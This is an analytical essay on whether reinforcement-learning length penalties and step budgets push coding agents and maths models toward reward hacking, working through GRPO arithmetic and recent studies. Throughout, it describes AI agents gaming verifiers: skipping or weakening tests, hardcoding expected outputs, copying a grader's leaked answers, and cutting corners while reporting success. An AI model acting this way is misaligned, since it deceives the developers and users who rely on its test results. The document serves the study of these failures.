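# Does training for short, cheap trajectories increase rule-breaking shortcuts?

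## How models are trained to be brief, and what counts as cheating

AI developers train many of their models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Often the training also favors short attempts, either by scoring them higher or by cutting long ones off. On some tasks, though, the shortest way to a good score is to cheat, so rewarding brevity could also reward cheating.

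Suppose a user gives a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands in a loop) a small software library that converts written durations into minutes. Given "-1 hour 30 minutes", the library returns −30 because it applies the minus sign only to the hour. A test expects −90 and fails. The user asks the agent to fix the bug and check two other functions that handle signs in the same way.

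One agent fixes a parser bug in 40 steps. It reads the parser, reproduces the bug, finds which other code relies on the old behaviour, rewrites the sign handling, checks the two neighbouring functions and runs the whole test suite. Another agent takes only 3 steps. It opens the test file, marks the failing test to be skipped, and runs the suite, which now reports no failures.

The example is invented, but it closely resembles real cases. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding agent that misread a duration in the same way. That agent averages 53.5 steps on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a real case of the short route, in a log-filtering task whose honest solution takes roughly eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 model found a leftover file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two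 calls.

### Training on pass or fail

A trajectory, which many papers call a rollout, is the record of one attempt (the model's reasoning, its tool calls and its final answer). When the attempt ends, a verifier decides whether it passes. In coding tasks the verifier is usually a test suite, so nobody has to read the code. The training algorithm then receives a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the older approach, in which a second model trained on human preferences assigns the reward.

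A common algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, say eight, and the algorithm scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average of the eight. If three of the eight pass, each passing attempt scores about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. Training then makes the above-average attempts a little more likely and the others a little less likely. Kim and colleagues use a close relative of GRPO that makes the same comparison, training on 32 tasks at a time with eight attempts at each.

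The algorithm gives every token in a passing attempt the same credit, so if one of the three passes came from skipping the test, the edit to the test file gets the same reward as an honest repair. But the algorithm can only reinforce behavior that occurs during training. Normann and colleagues note that a model that never solves a task has nothing to learn from, so they first show it worked examples. Presumably, a model that never tries the skip marker during training can't learn from the reward to use it either.

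### Why developers want shorter trajectories

Models are trained to be brief mostly because long runs are expensive. Each step of an agent's run is a new call to the model that resends the entire history so far. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyzed these costs in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*. With 100,000 tokens of history, one trivial file search can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new input, even though providers steeply discount text they have already processed. At similar history lengths, runs with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much as runs with fewer. Long sessions cost 10 to 100 times as much as short ones, and real sessions in two public collections averaged 84 and 87 steps.

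Users also complain about delay, and developers have a similar complaint about training. Kim and colleagues saw their model's reasoning grow longer with each round, which made later rounds slower and more expensive. They added a length penalty partly for that reason.

A good part of what developers want to cut is padding, so shorter output after training is not in itself suspicious. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys research on "overthinking", the habit of producing long, repetitive reasoning even for trivial questions. According to the research that *SmartThinker* (2026) draws on, accuracy tends to rise with length up to some middle point and then fall. One explanation, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the model second-guesses answers it already had right. Agents also make unnecessary tool calls. If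 the reward depends only on the final answer, extra calls carry no penalty, so making them is rational, as *CARE-PO* (2026) points out.

### Four kinds of efficiency pressure

Efficiency pressure is any feature of training or use that favours trajectories requiring fewer resources. It takes several forms, which affect a model in different ways.

The most direct way to train a model to be brief is a length penalty, a part of the training reward that shrinks as the trajectory grows. In the standard version, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a correct answer earns one point minus a small amount per token, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Kim and colleagues use a gentler version that penalizes only the tokens beyond an allowance. In both versions, only successful attempts earn a reward, so the penalty ranks passing attempts against each other, and the verifier alone determines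 which attempts pass.

A hard budget instead stops the attempt at a limit on tokens, steps or time. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method called ThinkPrune, which tightens the limit as training goes on. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), the model has to answer several problems within one shared budget. Long reasoning on the first problem lowers the model's reward only if it leaves too little room to answer a later one, whereas a per-token penalty lowers the reward for every extra token, useful or not. Some developers combine a limit with a penalty. Kim and colleagues, for example, give half the reward to a correct solution that ran into a limit.

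For agents, developers often penalize steps or tool calls instead. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a method called OTC-PO that builds a tool-use penalty into the reward. This is still a kind of length penalty, but the unit it counts matters. Normann and colleagues warn that an agent can use fewer rounds without doing any less work, because a round (one call to the model plus whatever tools it triggers) can contain several tool calls in parallel. Kim and colleagues saw something like this in a side experiment. When they reinforced trajectories that issued several tool calls at once, the average number of steps fell from 53.5 to 36.6, while the share of bugs solved fell only from 61.5% to 59.6%.

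Finally, a user can state a limit in the prompt, such as "solve this in under 200 tokens", or turn down a setting for reasoning effort. Models may not obey a stated limit. Zhu and Li cite studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often kept reasoning after being explicitly told to skip to the answer. A stated limit also doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only bring out a tendency to cheat that the model already has. Pressure during training could create a habit of cheating that remains after the pressure is removed, so evidence about prompts bears on a somewhat different worry.

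### Cheating, skimping and saving

In the failing-test example, the agent that added the skip marker used an exploit, a way to satisfy the verifier that breaks a rule or defeats the purpose of the task. Researchers call the use of exploits reward hacking. This kind is test tampering, and *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) lists its usual forms as added skips, weakened assertions and changed expected outputs. The agent could also have used an exploit that left the tests unchanged, such as a line in the parser that returns −90 whenever the input is exactly "-1 hour 30 minutes".

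Suppose instead that the agent repairs the sign handling properly but ends its run after 10 steps without opening the two neighbouring functions. The test passes legitimately and no rule forbids stopping, but the agent has done only one of the three things the user asked for. This is corner-cutting, which means doing less than the task called for without breaking a rule or attacking the verifier. Corner-cutting isn't harmless. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats failures of diligence as potential alignment failures, and acknowledges that there is no clear line between a model ignoring a mistake and missing it.

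A third agent might also take only 10 steps but do all the work. It searches once for the sign handling, opens all three functions in a single call, fixes what needs fixing and runs the full test suite. This solution is honest and less wasteful, which is what the developer wanted.

The three agents took 3, 10 and 10 steps, and each passed the test suite. Those results aren't enough to identify the agent that cheated, let alone the one that skimped. A longer run doesn't rule out either. Kim and colleagues looked at when their agent's failures happened and found that in nearly all of the latest ones, from step 80 onward, the agent had understood the task, found the right files, acknowledged that its patch was incomplete and submitted it anyway.

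Exploits and corner-cutting can be hard to tell apart. Skipping an optional check is corner-cutting, but skipping one that the instructions require breaks a rule, and Thaman counts it as an exploit. The distinction is even less clear in coding benchmarks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents one set of tests to work with, keeps another set hidden, and calls the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". Some of that gap comes from flagrant exploits, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had only memorised the test inputs. Some of it comes from programs whose features work individually but fail in combination, which could equally be due to corner-cutting or a lack of skill.

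Papers on efficient reasoning can be misleading here because they use "reward hacking" in a different sense. *HMPO* (2026) uses the term for very short, wrong answers that a model produces to collect the reward for brevity. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) applies it to an extreme case, a model whose reasoning shrank to zero tokens while its performance declined. These models didn't fool a verifier, because their wrong answers were still marked wrong. Such results show a badly balanced reward and a good deal of skimping, and they shouldn't count as evidence that length penalties produce exploits.

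### What would settle the question

To isolate the effect of efficiency pressure, an experimenter would train the same model on the same tasks twice, once with the pressure and once without. An exploit would have to be available to the model in both runs. The experimenter would also need a strict check that the model cannot influence to distinguish exploits from legitimate passes.

The last two requirements conflict. A developer can prevent test tampering by copying only the agent's finished work into a fresh environment and grading it there, which is the first step of the procedure in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026). This is sensible for training, but in this experiment exploits must be able to earn reward. Otherwise, the length penalty has no successful exploits to favour.

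*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks to identify cheating. The researchers rewarded models using a leaky verifier, an ordinary test runner that loads files the model has written, so those files can make it pass incorrect code. A strict verifier, used only for auditing, calls the model's function directly in an isolated process and compares the returned values with the expected ones. The researchers counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it passed the leaky check, failed the strict one, and contained one of three known tricks. They required all three conditions because suspicious code may never run, and code that doesn't cheat can fail the strict check for unrelated reasons.

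Even a strict check on the output misses some exploits. The answers o3 copied from the grader's file were correct, so comparing results would not have revealed the copying. Thaman found it in the log of files the model had read, and scores correctness and integrity separately for that reason. The Qwen Team likewise argues that tests check only the final state of the code, not how the agent reached it.

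Most published cases lack at least one of these ingredients, and how much a case can show depends largely on which one is missing. Hu and colleagues have the exploit and the strict check but put no pressure on length. Normann and colleagues compare a reward for success alone with rewards that add a bonus for speed or low cost, but their verifier checks for a random secret that changes with every run, so a model has little opportunity to fake success. Kim and colleagues trained with a length penalty and found that attempted hacks, mostly weakened tests, stayed at or below 3% of trajectories throughout. But their system restored the original tests before grading, so none of the attempts worked, and they introduced the penalty in the third round of training along with a new batch of tasks. The flat rate is mildly reassuring about that one agent, but it can't show what the penalty would have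 done if weakening a test had worked.

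## When a length penalty makes an exploit pay

Simple algebra shows when a length penalty gives an exploit an advantage. Suppose the model has only two strategies for the failing test described earlier, an honest one that repairs the parser and an exploit that skips the test. During training the model tries both, and the algorithm favours whichever gets more reward on average.

### Charging only the attempts that pass

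Let the honest strategy pass with probability *p* and the exploit with probability *q*. Let every honest attempt have length *h* and every exploit attempt have length *e*, both as fractions of the longest run the developer allows. The penalty strength, *a*, is the number of points that an attempt of maximum length loses.

The standard length penalty charges only passing attempts, so the honest strategy earns *p*(1 − *a*·*h*) on average, the exploit earns *q*(1 − *a*·*e*), and the exploit's lead is

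*q*(1 − *a*·*e*) − *p*(1 − *a*·*h*).

To illustrate, set *a* = 0.4, *h* = 0.7 and *e* = 0.3. An honest pass then earns 0.72 and an exploit that passes earns 0.88. (These numbers, and the pass rates below, are invented.)

On an easy task, where both strategies pass 95% of the time, the exploit has no lead over the honest strategy without a length penalty. The penalty gives it a lead of 0.95 × 0.16, or 0.152, so the developer has given the model an incentive to cheat on a task it could nearly always do honestly.

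The effect is different on a hard task. Suppose the honest strategy passes only 20% of the time and the exploit passes 95% of the time. Without a penalty, the exploit leads by 0.75. Adding the penalty narrows the lead to 0.692, because the penalty applies only to attempts that pass, and the exploit passes far more often.

The penalty changes the exploit's lead by *a*(*p*·*h* − *q*·*e*), so it helps the exploit whenever *p*/*q* is greater than *e*/*h*. With these lengths, that happens once the honest pass rate is above about 41%. This kind of penalty is therefore mainly a concern on tasks the model can already do. On harder tasks, the exploit is tempting even without the penalty, which adds little to the exploit's lead in raw reward or slightly reduces it.

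### Charging every attempt, or cutting attempts off

A developer could instead deduct points for length whether or not the attempt passes. The honest strategy then earns *p* − *a*·*h* on average, the exploit earns *q* − *a*·*e*, and the lead is

(*q* − *p*) + *a*(*h* − *e*).

The second term doesn't depend on the pass rates, so a shorter exploit gains the same 0.16 on every task.

| Exploit's lead | No penalty | Passing attempts charged | All attempts charged |
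|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task (both pass 95%) | 0 | 0.152 | 0.16 |
| Hard task (honest 20%, exploit 95%) | 0.75 | 0.692 | 0.91 |

With these numbers, penalizing the length of every attempt would also teach a model to abandon its hardest tasks, even if no exploit were available. On the hard task, an honest try now gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.28 = −0.08, while giving up immediately gets about 0. An honest try is better than giving up only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time. Penalizing only passing attempts avoids this, because failed attempts then get zero reward regardless of length.

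A hard budget can favour the exploit even without a length term in the reward. Suppose the honest strategy passes 60% of the time when it has enough steps to finish. A new step limit then cuts off many of those runs, which count as failures, and the pass rate falls to 20%. The exploit finishes well inside the limit and still passes 95% of the time, so its lead grows from 0.35 to 0.75, a bigger change than either penalty produced. The effect could be temporary if the model learns to do the same honest work in fewer steps, which is presumably easier when the developer tightens the limit gradually.

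### Why a tiny penalty can have a large effect

The comparison so far has used raw reward, but GRPO divides the difference between each attempt's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. This division matters a lot when every attempt passes.

Suppose a group of eight attempts at the easy task all pass, six honestly and two through exploits. Without a penalty, all eight earn 1, no attempt is above average, and the model learns nothing from the group. With the penalty, the honest attempts earn 0.72 and the exploits 0.88. The average is 0.76 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so each exploit scores +1.73 and each honest attempt −0.58. The group would get the same scores from a pass-or-fail reward if the two exploits had passed and all six honest attempts had failed.

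Making the penalty weaker doesn't help. If *a* were 0.004 instead of 0.4, the differences between rewards and the standard deviation would both be a hundred times smaller, so the scores would be the same. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only when the penalty is extremely small.) According to *Think Dense, Not Long*, developers keep the penalty small so that length doesn't dominate the reward. That precaution fails in a group where every attempt passes, because length is the only thing that varies. An algorithm that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation would give the exploits +0.12 and the honest attempts −0.04, and a hundredth of those scores under the weaker penalty.

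The division also undoes the mild reassurance about hard tasks. Consider a group with four exploits, all of which pass, and four honest attempts, one of which passes:

| Score within the group | No penalty | Passing attempts charged |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit (passes) | +0.77 | +0.85 |
| Honest attempt that passes | +0.77 | +0.46 |
| Honest attempt that fails | −1.29 | −1.28 |

The penalty narrows the exploit's average lead in this group from 0.75 to 0.70 in raw reward, but widens it from 1.55 to 1.69 in the normalized scores that GRPO uses. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking every passing reward by the same proportion would not change the lead. The lead widens because the penalty reduces the reward for an honest pass more than the reward for an exploit's pass. In this two-strategy model, a penalty on passing attempts widens the normalized lead for any mix of the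 strategies, as long as the exploit is shorter and passes at least as often.

Training can even discourage honest success. If six of the eight attempts are exploits that pass, one is an honest pass and one is a failure, the average reward is 0.75 and the honest pass gets 0.72. The penalty lowers the honest pass's score from +0.38 to −0.10, so training makes a correct and honest repair slightly less likely.

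Results in *Think Dense, Not Long* fit this account of easy tasks, although none involve cheating. Its researchers trained a small maths model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, using GRPO with the standard penalty. On grade-school problems, the average response fell from 1,700 tokens to 224, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On competition problems, which the model usually gets wrong, responses shortened by only 22% on average. The paper argues that a fixed penalty is too lenient on easy problems, but these figures are evidence for the opposite. They aren't a clean test of the division between easy and hard problems, because the training problems all came from competitions and the grade-school set was used only for evaluation.

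The remedy in that paper is to compare the lengths of correct answers only with each other, and to multiply the length term by the share of attempts in the group that pass. The model is then under little pressure to be brief on hard problems and more on easy ones. This is sensible for maths, where the checker is hard to fool, but where an exploit is available, exploits that pass also raise the pass rate. On the hard task above, the pass rate is 20% when every attempt is honest and 57.5% when half are exploits, so the shift to exploits would nearly triple the pressure to be brief.

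An allowance like the one Kim and colleagues used also softens the penalty. If the honest solution fits within the allowance, it incurs no penalty, so the penalty gives a shorter exploit no advantage. But the allowance has to be large enough for honest work on each task, which is difficult to guarantee across thousands of them.

### When the exploit is the longer route

Everything so far assumes that the exploit is shorter than honest work. If the two lengths are swapped, so that honest work takes 0.3 and the exploit 0.7, the signs flip. On the easy task the exploit now trails honest work by 0.152, and the penalty trains the model to do the work. Exploits could easily be longer in practice. Adding a skip marker takes one edit, but a model might spend many steps searching for the grader's files, working out how they operate and writing code to get around them. The length of real exploits is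 an empirical question, which a later section addresses.

A length penalty is still a poor defence against long exploits on hard tasks. With the lengths swapped, the exploit's lead on the hard task falls from 0.75 to 0.508, which is still a large incentive to cheat. To remove the lead, the developer would have to raise *a* to about 1.24, which would cut the reward for any passing attempt of length 0.7, honest or not, by 87%.

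Thinking about how to cheat also takes tokens. *Physics of RL* is a post that models how training might produce "reward-seeking", a habit of reasoning about what the grader wants and acting on it. The post assumes that this habit always increases reward, but a footnote excludes penalties on the length of a model's chain of thought. One commenter wanted the post to account for the tokens that reward-seeking uses. The commenter suggested that it might take fewer tokens overall if one habit replaces many separate skills, but more if the model needs those skills anyway.

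This suggests that a length penalty would favour exploits that need no deliberation. A model that reasons for a page about how the tests work would be penalised more than one that adds a skip marker without deliberating. If so, a penalty might reduce visible scheming in the chain of thought without reducing cheating. Neither the post nor the comment tests this conjecture.

### The model has to try the exploit first

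Training reinforces a higher-reward exploit only if the model sometimes uses it during training. The alignment research group Geodesic illustrates this with a toy model in which an AI can fail a task, complete it faithfully or hack it. The faithful strategy solves 80% of tasks and the hack always works. Each update pushes the AI towards a strategy in proportion to the strategy's advantage (how far its reward exceeds the current average) multiplied by the probability that the AI tries it. If the AI never tries the hack, training doesn't push it towards hacking, however large the hack's advantage.

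The outcome therefore depends heavily on how likely the hack is at the start. Geodesic's simulated model learns the hack if the hack and the faithful strategy start out equally likely, but it learns the faithful strategy first if the hack starts out rare. Once it has become good at the faithful strategy, the remaining gain comes from hacking, so with enough further training it switches to the hack. In simulations with small batches, some runs found the hack early by chance and then kept using it, even from starting points that looked safe on average.

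The toy model has no length penalty, but it shows why the 0.152 lead on the easy task could matter. Geodesic also proves that when two strategies earn equal rewards, whichever starts out more common becomes steadily more dominant, in an idealized version of training without sampling noise. Without a penalty, honesty and the exploit both earn 0.95 on the easy task, so training entrenches honesty in a model that starts out mostly honest. If a penalty gives the exploit any advantage in reward, the exploit eventually wins under the same idealized dynamics, regardless of where the model started.

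A rare exploit may take a long time to spread. With only the two strategies available, the share of an exploit that the model uses 1% of the time grows about 25 times more slowly than that of one it uses half the time. Dividing by the standard deviation partly compensates for this by giving a rare exploit a larger score when it does appear. At a rate of 1%, about 8% of groups of eight will contain an exploit, usually just one. If every attempt in such a group passes, the lone exploit scores +2.65, the highest score possible in a group of eight.

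Real models also have more than two strategies, and the most important one left out so far is honest work with fewer wasted steps. With a 50-step maximum and the same penalty strength, the 40-step repair in the failing-test example would score 0.68, an efficient 10-step repair 0.92 and the 3-step exploit 0.976. The exploit still scores highest, but the efficient repair gets most of the gain from being brief. If the model often finds efficient repairs and almost never changes the tests, the penalty will at first mostly make it more efficient. The exploit leads an efficient repair by only 0.056, but once all the long attempts have disappeared, GRPO would magnify that difference too, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

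### Measuring what training selects

Arguments like these are easy to make but hard to check, and researchers have recently begun trying to measure the pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on language models in several training set-ups. They say they want to give people a common way to test claims that have so far rested mostly on qualitative argument. The claim that length penalties encourage cheating is a good example.

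The framework predicts that more varied training, at a fixed amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments. Some exploits are strategies of this kind. For example, a skip marker works on almost any test written for the same testing tool, whereas each honest repair is different. If a length penalty favoured the marker on a few easy tasks, the model might therefore learn an exploit it could use on many others.

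*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that changes in a model's traits follow the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how a population's average shifts between generations. The equation makes the role of length easier to see. It splits the change into two parts. The first, selection, is the covariance between an output having the trait and becoming more likely after an update. The second, transmission, covers cases where the same output comes to count as having more or less of the trait. Whether a trajectory skips a test doesn't depend on which version of the model produced it, so transmission is zero for exploits.

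The selection part is easy to calculate for a trait that a trajectory either has or lacks. If 10% of attempts are exploits and an update makes those attempts 5% more likely on average, the share of exploits rises by 0.1 × 0.05, from 10% to 10.5%. If no attempts are exploits, the covariance is zero and the share doesn't change.

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker when training makes it more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it. They simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, rewarded a hidden measure of quality, and tracked an unrelated trait that happened to correlate with it. The reward was always the same, but the trait became more common when it accompanied high quality and less common when it accompanied low quality.

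They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly, and they varied how often the suggestion was right. The covariance formula closely matched the measured changes in how strongly wrong suggestions swayed the model during training. This supports using the formula to track an unrewarded habit in a real model, though the model was tiny and the reward had no length penalty.

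A length penalty makes short passing attempts more likely, so it would also make exploits more likely to the extent that those short attempts are exploits. A developer could estimate this effect before adding the penalty by sampling a few thousand attempts from the current model, checking the passing ones for exploits and comparing their lengths. The penalty will initially raise the exploits' share if they are mostly among the shortest passes and lower it if they are mostly among the longest. The developer would need to repeat the estimate as training continued, because every update changes the model's mix of strategies and because a sample could miss an exploit that the model uses once in a hundred thousand attempts.

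## Maths models trained to reason briefly

Most research on length penalties uses maths problems, because a program can check the answers and because reasoning models write so much while solving them. Arora and Zanette ran one of the first such experiments in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (February 2025). The experiment is now dated, because its models are small and other researchers have found faults in its method. But several later papers still use it as a baseline, and it reports more than most papers do about what the model stopped writing.

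Their reward is a version of the standard length penalty, which applies only to correct answers. The penalty depends on how many standard deviations the answer's length is above or below the average for correct answers to the same problem, and an S-shaped function keeps it between 0 and α, the penalty strength. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.90, one a standard deviation shorter scores about 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer scores about 0.85. A correct answer of any length scores higher than a wrong one.

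The two models had 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had distilled both from its much larger R1 reasoning model. They were then trained on 3,200 problems with numerical answers, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. Each model made eight attempts at a problem, and training lasted only 100 steps, or about 20 hours.

A penalty of α = 0.2 cut the 7B model's output by 48% and its accuracy by 4%, averaged over five test sets. The effects differed greatly between easy and hard problems. The table shows accuracy and average tokens per answer on grade-school problems (GSM8K), harder problems (MATH500) and a competition for strong school students (AIME 2024).

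| 7B model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.0%, 1,547 | 93.2%, 4,086 | 56.3%, 12,837 |
| Trained, no penalty | 92.6%, 1,271 | 92.7%, 3,416 | 54.1%, 11,800 |
| Trained, α = 0.2 | 87.2%, 263 | 89.1%, 2,121 | 52.3%, 9,410 |
| Trained, α = 0.4 | 83.6%, 133 | 84.4%, 1,678 | 49.9%, 8,798 |

Training with a penalty of α = 0.2 lowered scores by 5.4 points on the easiest set and 1.8 on the hardest, AIME, compared with the same training without a penalty. The AIME figure is the least certain because the exam has only 30 questions. The model shortened its answers to easy questions by far the most, apparently too much.

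Answers also became shorter without a length penalty. Arora and Zanette traced most of this to popular training software, which averages the training signal over the tokens in each response. This reinforces each token in a short correct answer more strongly than each token in a long one. When they corrected this, answers no longer shrank on MATH500 or AIME, though they still did on GSM8K. Anyone comparing training with and without efficiency pressure would need to check for this effect, because it may put some pressure on the run meant to have none.

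### Was the lost text waste or checking?

Some of the reasoning was clearly unnecessary. When asked for 1 + 1, the original 7B model wrote more than a page, discussing apples, Boolean algebra, Roman numerals and Euclid before answering 2. After training with α = 0.4, it answered in a few lines.

The variation in length among the original model's correct answers gives a rough idea of how much they could be shortened. On GSM8K, the shortest correct answer out of eight was on average 44% shorter than the mean correct answer, compared with only 26% on AIME. Training with α = 0.2 cut GSM8K answers by 83%, well beyond the 44% seen in the original model.

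Arora and Zanette also counted words that usually signal backtracking or checking. Backtracking words such as "wait" and "actually" fell from 19.14 per MATH500 answer to 5.56 at α = 0.2 and 6.39 at α = 0.4. Checking words such as "check" and "verify" fell from 4.60 to 1.53 at α = 0.2 and 1.18 at α = 0.4. They published no count for the model trained without a penalty, so part of the fall may come from the training rather than the penalty.

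Shorter answers tend to contain fewer checking words, so it helps to divide the count by length. The original model used about 1.1 checking words per thousand tokens. At α = 0.1 the rate was still about 1.2, although answers were 37% shorter and accuracy had slipped to 91.0%. At α = 0.2 the rate fell to 0.7. Keyword counts are crude, but these suggest that a mild penalty reduced checking roughly in proportion to answer length, while a stronger one reduced it by proportionally more.

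The line between waste and checking is also hard to draw in principle. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) classifies all reasoning after the first correct answer as inefficient, even though it may include verification. A second model finds the sentence where the correct answer first appears, and the training algorithm gives the text after it less credit. On MATH500, their 7B model wrote 36% less and its accuracy rose from 92.8% to 94.4%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, it scored two to three points lower than a model trained without these measures, and the researchers suspect that aggressive shortening removed steps the harder problems needed.

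This definition of waste relies on hindsight. The trainer can tell that the first answer was right, but the model has to check, and a check that adds nothing to one attempt catches a mistake in another. By this definition, a coding agent wastes steps when it runs the full test suite after a correct fix. If a penalty teaches the agent to skip that run, the agent is cutting corners rather than cheating.

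### Why simple penalties damage accuracy

In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used about 200,000 GPU hours to study how this kind of training unfolds. Their standard reward gave one point for a correct answer of at most 4,000 tokens and nothing otherwise. They trained a 1.5B model with this reward, and with several other length rewards, and saw the same two stages each time. In the first, average length dropped quickly, from roughly 6,000 tokens to 2,000, and the model's attempts became less varied. In the second, length stayed flat while the model got better at solving problems within the new limit. Accuracy often dipped and then recovered, so the same penalty could look harmful or harmless depending on when in training the model was tested.

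If a model already used an exploit occasionally, the first stage of training would probably be the dangerous one, because the model is then moving rapidly towards whichever of its successful attempts are short. This is a guess, since these models had no exploit to use.

The results depended heavily on the difficulty of the training problems. When Wu and colleagues used only problems that the model solved at most half the time, its answers became very short and it stopped double-checking. They attribute this to the scarcity of correct answers. A single correct answer among four attempts gets three times the score that each correct answer gets when three of the four are right, so the few short correct answers to hard problems have a disproportionate influence on training. Training on easier problems was stable, and the model did about as well on AIME 2025 as one trained on all the problems.

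*Think Dense, Not Long* identifies two faults in the standard length penalty. One, which it calls "dilution of the length baseline", arises because wrong answers receive no length penalty but still count in GRPO's group average. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and average 4,000 tokens. The algorithm then effectively compares their length with 1,000 tokens, a quarter of 4,000, so a correct answer of average length counts as 3,000 tokens too long. If six attempts were correct, the comparison point would be 3,000 tokens and the same answer would count as only 1,000 too long. Correct answers therefore lose the most credit on the hardest problems, where the fewest attempts succeed.

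The other fault is that the penalty has the same strength whatever the difficulty, although hard problems need longer reasoning. The paper's repair, described earlier, addresses both faults and did better than the standard penalty on easy and hard problems alike. These are its results for the 1.5B model distilled from R1:

| 1.5B model | GSM8K (easy) | AIME 2025 (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.2%, 1,683 tokens | 21.9%, 12,158 tokens |
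| Trained, no penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 |
| Trained, standard penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 |
| Trained, repaired penalty | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 |

Most of the repair's benefit on easy problems came from shortening the reasoning less. The repaired model used nearly three times as many tokens on GSM8K as the model with the standard penalty. The researchers also warn that too strong a setting could still lead the model to skip necessary verification on extremely hard problems.

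### The repairs, and whether they would discourage cheating

A verifier that accepts an exploit counts it as a correct answer. Many changes that protect correct answers therefore also protect exploits, and a fix that preserves accuracy may not reduce the incentive to cheat.

The simplest fix is to penalise length only in correct answers, as Arora and Zanette did from the start. The penalty developed for the Kimi k1.5 model also applies to long wrong answers, which can reward giving up. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, applied that penalty from the beginning of training on logic puzzles, and the model's answers quickly collapsed to very short ones. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that their experiments showed penalising only correct answers to be more stable but did not explain why it resists collapse. By the earlier reward arithmetic, this approach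 also removes some of an exploit's reward advantage on hard tasks, but almost none on easy ones.

Wrong answers still have to count as failures. Wu and colleagues left them out of training, so the model learned only from correct answers, which earned a point if they were short and nothing if they were overlong. The reward then depended only on length. After about 400 steps, the model stopped reasoning and wrote very short answers.

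Yuan and colleagues go further and delay the penalty, applying it only while accuracy on the current batch is within a set distance of the best so far (five percentage points in the logic experiment). They also penalise a correct answer only if it is longer than the shortest correct one by more than a set margin, such as 200 tokens. On the logic puzzles, their method reached 93% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary training and 68% for Arora and Zanette's penalty, which was active throughout. The final model's answers shrank from 2,632 tokens to 535.

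Late switching gives a model time to become good at honest work, which should make exploits rarer when the penalty arrives. But by then nearly every attempt passes, so length decides which ones training favours. In Geodesic's simulations, a rare hack could still become dominant with enough further training, so the delay may only postpone the problem. The slack helps even less. It is measured from the shortest answer the verifier accepts, so a single 300-token exploit would make an honest 3,000-token solution count as 2,500 tokens too long. A fixed allowance, like the one Kim and colleagues used, doesn't have this weakness.

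Scaling the penalty by difficulty has a clearer benefit for accuracy. When *Think Dense, Not Long* removed the scaling but kept the rest of its method, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, while accuracy on MATH500 barely changed. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) points out that a strong penalty can push the reward for a long correct answer towards zero, leaving it little higher than the reward for a wrong one.

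The scaling helps less against cheating, because it concentrates the pressure to be brief on easy tasks, where a length penalty is most worrying. Wu and colleagues' advice to train on easy problems carries less risk because they use a cut-off. If honest work fits within a 4,000-token cut-off, a 300-token exploit earns the same reward, whereas under a per-token penalty it would earn more.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) rescales rewards within each group instead of subtracting a penalty. It divides an attempt's reward by 1 + α × (its length ÷ the group's average length). If α were one third, a correct answer of average length would keep 75% of its reward, and one of half that length would keep about 86%. A wrong answer has no reward to rescale, so shortening it doesn't change its reward. For pass-or-fail tasks, this is another way to penalise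 length only in correct answers, but it also works when the verifier awards partial marks.

In their comparison after 800 training steps, results differed sharply between hard problems (AIME 2024) and easier ones (MATH500). Relative to ordinary GRPO, a 4,000-token cut-off lowered the AIME score by 8.5 points and the MATH500 score by less than a point. Arora and Zanette's penalty lowered the MATH500 score by 26.7 points but did not lower the AIME score. Rescaling scored higher than ordinary GRPO on both, with 32% fewer tokens on AIME and 58% fewer on MATH500.

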